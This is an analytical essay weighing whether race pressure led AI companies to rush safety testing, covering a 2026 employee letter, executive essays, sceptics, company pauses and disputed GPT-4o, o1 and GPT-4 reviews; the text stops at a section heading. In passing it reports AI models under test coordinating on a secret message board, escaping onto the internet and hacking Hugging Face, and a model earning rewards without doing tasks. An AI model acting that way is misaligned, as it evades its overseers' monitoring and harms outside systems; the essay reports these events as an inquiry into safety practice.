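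Some headlines suggested a stronger demand than the letter made. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* explained that the letter was "not a call to stop". The headline on Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, mentioned an "AI slowdown plan", but the article made clear that the letter didn't ask any company to slow down at that time. Neither headline is false, but someone who read only the headlines could easily think more than a thousand employees wanted AI slowed that summer.

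Some signers called for a slowdown, including Gao, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Others were much less sure. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI signer wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

Even a careful reader can misdescribe the letter. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But in another interview, which Mowshowitz quotes, he described them as saying that competitive pressure was "pushing them to put out products faster than they know how to control". The letter doesn't say this. The worry it expresses is about the pace of research, not product releases.

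#### Who signed and what they added

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day. That was a small share of the companies' staff, but it included many of the most senior people:

- **Anthropic:** chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann.
- **OpenAI:** chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen.
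- **Google DeepMind:** chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment.
- **Meta:** chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

Other signatories included Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest two years earlier and now works at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the few people to sign both this letter and *A Right to Warn*. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

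OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace. Anthropic said that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. In the statements that Mowshowitz reproduces, both companies talked about the technology and did not repeat the letter's sentence about competitive pressure, though endorsing a letter that contains that sentence is an admission of a kind.

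Meta's leadership was split, so it's an exaggeration to say that every company admits to being trapped. The Next Web reported that on the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked the rival labs and called their discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

The personal comments are franker about rivalry than the letter. Nanda wrote of "incentives to go as fast as you can, even if there are risks". Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, warned against a "mindless race". Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". His wish that progress in his own field were harder illustrates the trap better than most of the general statements do.

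Micah Carroll's comment is the most closely tied to safety work, because he works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI. He expected the stakes to rise with new models every couple of weeks, and feared that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up". He is well placed to make that forecast, but he didn't say that those efforts had already fallen behind or that anyone had cut them short. The signers all commented in a personal capacity, and none of those quoted here described a launch.

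#### Is the wording too soft?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, went through the letter clause by clause and decided that it was "softpedaling". He disliked the opening about a better future that isn't guaranteed. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, somebody would close it without first praising its benefits for commuters.

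He approved of the clause about losing control. But he thought "to realize AI's potential" implied that AI is basically good and needs only a little extra care. He also thought the public would read "address emerging risks" as a promise to fix models that break out of test environments, while the signers had in mind something closer to the end of humanity.

Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was the softest sentence and was sad that it wasn't stronger. He thought the complaint about AI's potential was right in direction but too harsh. He entirely conceded the point about "emerging risks", replying that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the correct choice. He thought the drafters had got about as much as they could, since a blunter letter would have lost signers and a milder one would have been worth less.

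Both of them treat the text as the product of a negotiation. The lack of any mention of shortened tests therefore means very little, because the executives would not have signed a text that accused employers of cutting corners. The sentence about competitive pressure is stronger evidence, since the executives were willing to sign it.

The signers agree less about the remedy. Four months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. He argued that it's easy to support the idea but much harder to defend any particular mechanism. Some signers may have had in mind a treaty with China, and others a delay of a few weeks.

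### The executives who agree

Executives help set a company's pace, so their explanation of it should carry more weight than a researcher's. Their admissions are also harder to dismiss, since OpenAI can hardly say that its chief scientist didn't see the whole picture, as it can about a former safety researcher.

#### Jakub Pachocki

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about what OpenAI is building. He wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry.

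A less quoted passage is better evidence for the trap. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier", but stressed that this didn't mean he thought greatly accelerating the research was "the right collective action". Because he was in charge of OpenAI's research, he could speak about its motives with more authority than any of the departing researchers.

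This is evidence about research priorities, though, not about dates. It may also reflect ambition as much as fear of a rival. Earlier in the essay, Pachocki explained that OpenAI began seeking far more computing power around 2017, before Anthropic and xAI existed, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier.

Mowshowitz (2026), writing about the essay in *An Alien Mind*, went further and blamed competitive pressure for OpenAI's research priorities. Pachocki had mentioned that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but was prioritizing self-improvement and automated alignment research. Pachocki himself attributed this choice to urgency, some of it about getting AI to help with safety. He also argued that the world needs strong AI to defend itself against dangerous AI, a reason for speed that would apply even without commercial competition.

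OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model three days before the essay appeared. Pachocki called Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but wrote that OpenAI could rely less and less on one of its main safety tools, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He came no closer than this to criticising a release, and he didn't say that OpenAI had launched Astra too early or shortened any check on it. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that OpenAI published a second post the same day as the essay, reporting that its research organisation now used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Sam Altman shared the essay and called it important.

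#### Dario Amodei

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. According to paddo, Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". paddo took this to mean that the two had never disagreed about the facts, but the quote doesn't show which parts Amodei agreed with. Since Coxon had told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, Amodei could agree with him without admitting that the company had shortened any test.

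On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. In July he had only signed a request for tools that might be needed later. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development since about that summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

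His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so it needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The order of the steps fits the trap well. Evaluators come first because they let each company check what the others are doing, and the steps that would slow anyone down require rivals to act together. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some other large AI companies had joined the call within days.

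The essay is also a rare statement by a chief executive on whether speed itself adds to the danger. Amodei thought an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. In 2023 he had dismissed the idea of a pause because models were then too weak to learn much from. If his current view is right, every month lost to competition leaves less time to reduce that risk, but this is a forecast, like Coxon's warning.

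He was more guarded about his own company. He wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", but that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed". Pachocki, similarly, wrote about what the field should do next and named no OpenAI test or launch that had been too hasty. It is much safer for a leader to write that competition makes everyone go too fast than to write that their company cut a test to five days because of a rival's launch. The specific admission would put the blame on one company instead of the whole industry, and might bring that company before a court. Leaders who knew of such a decision would have good reason to keep it out of an essay, so its absence is weak evidence that it never happened.

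#### Could one company slow down alone?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter by saying, "They could just stop." Amodei replied to that sort of objection on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Only infeasibility is part of the trap. Amodei wouldn't stop even if everyone else did, because he wants AI's benefits and believes people can build it safely, so some of the speed is a choice. He also admitted that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example works best when the company is ahead, and that being ahead "accelerates the field".

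Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepted that countries are in a trap but rejected Amodei's conclusion. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so China would probably have to agree to slow down too. They want a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. The disagreement concerns an assumption central to the trap. Ash keeps its pace because it treats Birch's choice as fixed, but if a visible sacrifice by Ash would change Birch's mind, moving first might be the way out.

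Anthropic had by then tried a small version. The same essay revealed a delay in training the company's next model, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't seem to think, at least that morning, that it had given up its position.

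So a company can slow down by weeks on its own. The length of the delay may give a rough idea of how strong the pressure is. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. Part of that gap may be ordinary caution about a new rule, but part is probably due to the risk of losing ground to competitors by going first.

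## The case that the testimony shows little: companies, sceptics and insiders who saw no corners cut

A company that can put off its next model by six weeks may be under less pressure than its staff believe. Sceptics go further and doubt that the testimony shows anything unusual, which they can do without accusing anyone of lying. Some say that technology companies always wear people out before a launch, and others that warnings about AI are good for business. Sceptics can also point to an engineer who described a frantic launch without complaining about safety, and to times when companies stopped work or delayed a model.

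### Deadlines are ordinary

Engineers at most technology companies work to launch dates, and many of them would have liked more time. A complaint about deadlines from inside an AI company doesn't show that the company is unusual unless someone can compare it with others.

Calvin French-Owen had co-founded the data company Segment before he joined OpenAI, so he could compare it with another company. He wrote in his July 2025 memoir, *Reflections on OpenAI* (excerpted by Hasnain), that OpenAI in many ways "resembles early Meta", with a hit consumer app, immature infrastructure and "a desire to move really quickly". Many of its engineers had come from Meta, so some of the hurry may have come with them and had little to do with rivals. OpenAI also grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000 in the year he was there, and a company where most people are new will probably have chaotic deadlines whether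 or not it has competitors.

His memoir also contains the best reply to this argument. He wrote that he had never seen an organisation of any size go from an idea to a freely available product as fast as OpenAI did with Codex, its coding assistant, so the pace was unusual even for his industry. Willison also quotes his remark that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos", the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Even if the pace were normal for a photo-sharing app, it might be much too fast for a model that can break into other companies' computers.

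Still, the sceptics are right about vague complaints. We learn almost nothing about safety from hearing that everyone was exhausted before a launch. William Saunders's remark about rushed safety work is different, because he was talking about the checks themselves. Pointing out that other companies have shipping dates too doesn't address his concern.

### Warnings as advertising

The best-known version of this argument comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar". On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, which are less able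 to afford compliance.

Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had shared an essay of his own about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. So Sacks was accusing an executive of lobbying, not responding to a departing researcher or to any claim about a hurried test. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

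Critics said similar things about the July 2026 employee letter. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and finds merit in all of them. According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks returned to the subject that September, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

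Company leaders do tend to hold views about safety that suit their businesses. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) sets out what several of them published in the week of the letter:

- Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of every kind, argued that open models, which anyone can download, help defenders.
- Dario Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, called for mandatory safety testing. He also wanted tighter controls on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's.
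- Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta wants to put a personal AI in everyone's hands, described broad access as a safeguard.

None of this makes any of them wrong. Someone can distrust the speaker and still accept the claim, as Dave Karpf, a persistent critic of technology executives' manifestos, did in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and argued that Amodei shouldn't be the one to set the pace. But he agreed ("Yes, absolutely") with Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom.

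The charge of regulatory capture is also weaker against a call to slow the whole frontier than against a call for more paperwork, because a limit on training the most capable models would restrict the largest companies first. The limit might still benefit them if it kept rivals from catching up, so the motive isn't absurd, but it's less obvious than Sacks suggested.

The argument fits executives far better than researchers who resign and give up pay, since people who leave gain little from a former employer's publicity. Current employees are somewhere in between. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, as Nolan reported. His colleague Samuel Marks, posting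 in a personal capacity, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Hubinger's 10% figure might conceivably impress a customer, but it's hard to see how admitting the lack of a plan helps a company that is about to sell shares.

Marketing explains some of the four claims better than others. A company may benefit if people think its product is dangerously powerful, but not if they think it rushed the testing. The marketing argument is therefore a reason to discount what executives say about danger, and perhaps about rivalry, but it barely weakens complaints about shortened safety work.

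### An engineer who saw speed without neglect

French-Owen is the sceptics' best witness. He joined OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that there was no "personal drama" behind his decision to leave. He published the memoir because he thought there was "a lot of smoke and noise" about OpenAI but few first-hand accounts of working there.

He described the Codex launch in enough detail that colleagues could contradict him. According to Shibu, a team of 17, including eight engineers and four researchers, worked until 11 p.m. or midnight most nights and came in at weekends during the seven-week sprint. He wasn't sure he had ever worked on anything with as much impact.

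He wrote that more people at OpenAI worked on safety than outsiders might guess. Most of them dealt with practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, and fewer with the possibility of an AI that seeks power. He thought the company should publish more of their work.

French-Owen's account is evidence that a punishing schedule doesn't always mean neglected safety work. It also fits Daniel Kokotajlo's count of departures better than it first appears to, because Kokotajlo counted only people working on the dangers of future systems, and French-Owen thought those dangers were not the company's focus.

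He can't rebut the earlier complaints, though, because he only joined OpenAI in the month that Jan Leike resigned and GPT-4o launched, three months after Saunders left. He was also an engineer on a coding product, and may have seen little of the tests that OpenAI ran on its most capable models. Any checks specific to Codex had to fit into the same seven weeks. He gave no sign that anyone had skipped one, which is some evidence that corners weren't cut, but mainly on Codex.

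Coxon's statement that he saw no compromise at Anthropic has a similar limit.

### Companies that stopped

If rivals made delay impossible, there would be no delays, and there have been several:

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Release of an open model | Indefinitely, when announced | More safety tests |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Faulty environments |
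| July–August 2026 | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Its models had reached real systems during tests |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Astra's hacking ability |
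| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for completing tasks. The environments are the practice tasks and the software around them.

OpenAI's July 2025 delay of its open-source model helps the sceptics' case because the company didn't tie it to an accident. Sam Altman had already postponed the model once and was due to release it the following week when he said the company needed time for more tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

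#### OpenAI and Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns.

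OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

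Sceptics can fairly say the system worked. OpenAI had written its rules in December 2023, a test result triggered them, and the company changed its schedule to fit the safety work, which is the opposite of what Saunders described.

But the warning about Astra came soon after a very public accident involving other OpenAI models, and the company cited both as reasons for slowing down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that models under test swapped notes on a secret message board through May and June. They broke out onto the internet, and staff cleaned up. Two days later the models broke out again, and OpenAI didn't realise until July, when Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI later admitted that its closest monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

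Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, blamed speed, telling the newspaper that the companies were moving so fast that they were "not taking the time to do things well". She had left the board in 2023, so this was an outsider's judgement. The gap in monitoring could also have come from an oversight or a wish to save money. But the August pause doesn't count against her explanation, because pausing after a problem doesn't show that work was slow before it.

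People who welcomed the pauses also noticed their timing. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote "Next time let's do it proactively" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Nolan also observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers, so anyone who dismisses warnings about AI as advertising has the same reason to discount the pauses.

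#### Anthropic's April freeze

Anthropic is a better example because it stopped work before any public accident. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had been learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

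That is a lot for a company to give up in the middle of a race, but the reason for the freeze supports the other side. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them". During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. Anthropic suspects that flaws it missed may have contributed to that summer's incidents.

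Anthropic has said in its own name that its work moved faster than a safety check, and it gave more detail than most of the researchers who resigned in protest. It named no deadline or competitor, so the account is evidence of speed but not yet of race pressure. Anthropic also published the account on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful all along. The earliest of the break-ins it disclosed that summer dated from April, the month of the freeze, and the company conceded that its security drive that spring had missed evaluations.

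#### The November delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model is harder to dismiss. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei was prepared to extend the delay in January if progress on safety and security fell short.

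However, he called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported. He accepted the delay, but he measured it against his rivals' positions, which is what we'd expect if competition puts pressure on the schedule.

Starting to train a model later also doesn't give anyone more time to test a finished one, so a remark quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* is more relevant. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently delayed some launches because its tools for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while testing continued. Sceptics most need evidence of this kind of restraint, because a finished model earns nothing while it waits and a competitor can overtake it. But in the passage Johnson quotes,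 Amodei doesn't name the models or say how long they waited, so we can't compare the delays with rivals' launches at the time.

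## Was safety work shortened to meet launch dates?

Most complaints about hurried testing don't specify a model, date or decision, so outsiders can't check them, just as they can't check Amodei's unnamed delays. The few complaints that do are the best available evidence on the third claim, that a company cut or hurried safety work to meet a launch date.

Witnesses who say testing was shortened often don't say what it was shorter than, and the difference matters. They may mean that testers got less time than they planned, less than they had for the previous model, or less than the job needed.

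### GPT-4o, May 2024

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It then wrote a Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for catching models that could help cause a catastrophe. Testers score each model on hacking, weapons such as biological ones, persuasion, and acting without human help. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the scores and advises the company's leaders. If a model scores "high" in any of the four areas, OpenAI is supposed to hold it back until safeguards bring the score down to "medium". GPT-4o was the first big opportunity to use these rules.

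Some of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. The newspaper cited three anonymous people "familiar with the matter", which leaves open whether any of them ran a test. They said testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week although employees complained, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Invitations to a launch party had gone out before testing began.

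The launch party is the most quoted detail, but it is probably the least important, because companies plan parties early and can cancel them. The invitations could have preceded only the final round of tests, since outside testers had been working on early versions of GPT-4o since the start of March.

A fourth anonymous source is more useful. This was the member of the preparedness team who called the timing "squeezed". He was defending OpenAI, and said that his team had the full support of top executives and hadn't "skirted on" the tests, so what he conceded carries extra weight. He also explained how the team got ready:

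1. In April he saw that time would be tight and spoke to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
2. A few weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed so that it could start the moment the final model arrived.
3. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.
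4. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

The trouble OpenAI took over the tests suggests that it cared about them, but its plan treated the launch date as fixed. A bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but not the date. The advisers, who were best placed to object, also lost time. The representative said the team's own verdict was "Let's not do it again."

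OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was "stressful for our teams". Held said that OpenAI had held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time for testing in future. That promise is close to an admission that a week was too short, though a company might also make it only to reduce the stress on its staff.

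#### Nine days and a refused request

The Wall Street Journal returned to the episode on 27 September 2024. According to Slashdot's summary of the article, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, employees reported rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. Four days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline through their own sources in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One source said that teams had nine days for the safety assessments and worked "20-hour-plus days" to finish.

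Nine days and "a single week" probably describe the same period. The launch was on Monday 13 May, and the working week before it plus the weekends on either side makes nine days. The twenty-hour days are harder to believe, because nine in a row would leave only four hours a day for everything else, including sleep. The source was probably describing the worst days.

The same source also described a specific decision, which is rarer and more valuable evidence than a description of strain. Safety teams had asked Murati for more time before other launches, and she had sometimes delayed those launches over the commercial teams' objections. This time they "pleaded" with her, and she said the date couldn't move. The reporters' sources attributed her refusal largely to Google, whose developer conference began the day after the launch. If this account is right, safety staff lost an ability to delay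 launches that they had sometimes had in practice. Murati could confirm or deny it.

Kahn and colleagues also reported that OpenAI hadn't entirely finished or verified its safety testing by launch day, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to launch. The preparedness representative had said that a week was enough to complete the tests. These accounts could both be true if the tests had run but nobody had finished checking the results. The fallback plan would then have offered less protection than it seems to, because OpenAI could only switch to the older version if it saw an alarming result before the launch.

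#### What OpenAI published

In the system card it released that August, OpenAI wrote that it had run the preparedness tests throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". It gave no dates for the sweep, so we can't tell from the card how long the testers had.

The results do suggest that GPT-4o was far from posing most of the dangers on the list. It solved 19% of the high-school-level hacking challenges, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. It failed all 100 attempts at tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself and keep running on its own. Two outside groups also tested it. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, saw no significant increase in those abilities over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. But both groups did this work after OpenAI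 had launched the text version, so OpenAI didn't have their findings when it decided to launch.

According to the card, OpenAI measured how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was by surveying more than 3,800 people and asking for their opinions again a week later. That study could hardly have started and finished within the disputed week of testing, so OpenAI must have done at least some of the voice work earlier or later. The complaints therefore apply mainly to the text tests, which made up most of the framework's measurements.

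#### The persuasion score

Persuasion was the only category where GPT-4o scored above "low". Its articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put the text version slightly above the threshold for "medium".

A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold and told others at the company that the true rating might be "high". A confirmed "high" rating before the launch would have meant holding the model back.

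OpenAI didn't deny that somebody had obtained higher ratings. It said that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely, but this is weak evidence because people who have been talked into something seldom report it as a safety problem. OpenAI also blamed a methodological flaw in the later tests, and it may well be right. In the card, it wrote that GPT-4o's text "did not score higher than Medium risk", which is what we'd expect if it had already thrown out the faulty tests. But someone reading that sentence wouldn't learn that those tests had existed.

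Of these accounts, this one comes closest to linking a rushed test to a danger it might have missed. Even if the higher score was a mistake, OpenAI had to work that out while the public was already using the model. A few more weeks might have let it settle the question before release.

#### Staff expected the model to pass

The Post also reported that many of the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests. This greatly weakens the fourth claim in this case, since many of them didn't think OpenAI was releasing something dangerous.

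They are more believable on the third claim, though, because fear of the model wasn't affecting their view of the schedule. They objected that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered. If a company gets used to doing this while its models are harmless, it may keep doing it when one isn't.

Their confidence may also explain why leaders felt able to set the date so early. Setting it early would be reasonable if the tests were a formality, but their purpose is to catch problems nobody expected. Tired people who expect a model to pass may also dismiss an odd result.

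People at OpenAI conceded that the company had compressed its testing of GPT-4o to fit a launch date. It is still disputed whether the compressed schedule left any test undone or any result unchecked.

### o1, September 2024

On 12 September 2024, two months after Held had promised more time for testing, OpenAI released o1, a model designed to reason through problems before answering. Kahn and colleagues reported that many of the teams under Murati were convinced it wasn't ready but were overruled. They wrote that Sam Altman wanted to release it almost as soon as training finished, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Most of this came from a single anonymous source, who said that some staff found the model too inconsistent and not safe enough to release.

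The same source said OpenAI's "post-training" team, which refines a trained model's answers to make them more helpful and safer, was still working on o1 weeks after the launch, though such work is normally finished before a launch. OpenAI had released only a preview and a smaller version, and companies often keep improving a preview. It would be more worrying if the unfinished work was mainly about safety, but the source didn't say how much of it was.

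OpenAI answered through two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and the retired general Paul Nakasone, who said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". They have more standing than a spokesperson, but their statement is as general as the complaint about readiness and doesn't address the order of the steps.

### Missed approvals, 2022 and 2023

Three older allegations are about approvals rather than too little testing time. In each, someone allegedly skipped or misdescribed a safety review.

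#### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some of his colleagues believed this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested the new Bing without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

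Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. His account matched Microsoft's February 2023 statement in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models".

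Microsoft later reversed its denial and confirmed that it had used GPT-4 in the Bing tests, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian outlet Madhyamam. The confirmation reportedly came after the New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. If so, Kokotajlo was right about the model, and Microsoft took nearly two years to correct its denial.

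According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed *A Right to Warn*, said it was "kind of completely ignored".

The documents don't settle whether Microsoft skipped the review. Digital Trends reproduced a user's post about a bot called "Sidney", which Microsoft had apparently tested in India and Indonesia in the months before the official announcement, but a user can't tell which model is answering. In a 2023 description of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4. That account is slightly at odds with Shaw's remark about a predecessor, and it leaves open whether the companies did the review before or after the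 test in India, which is the point in dispute.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was the company in a hurry. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the India test. *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (Lokmat Times, 2023) cites a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. These accounts support the claim that Microsoft bypassed a safety check, but they don't explain why, and none mentions a deadline for the India test.

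#### What Altman told the board and Murati

According to a related allegation, Altman assured OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved a range of features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a board member, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel hadn't approved the most controversial ones. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and another turned it into a personal assistant. GPT-4 didn't come out until the following March, so the panel still had time to review both. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether the board could rely on what it was told than about whether unapproved features reached the public.

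The last of the three, the false claim of legal clearance that Murati described under oath, has the best evidence. The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was preparing in 2023. When Murati asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, about the claim in a Slack message, he answered that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The accounts of hurried testing lack this combination of sworn testimony and a written reply from the time. An OpenAI representative described the matter as "not a big deal".

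The false statement about the review doesn't show that the review was skipped, since Murati's question may have caught the mistake in time. Still, Altman had much more say over launch dates than anyone else in these accounts, and the mistake would have made a launch easier.

### From months to days: the *Financial Times* report of April 2025

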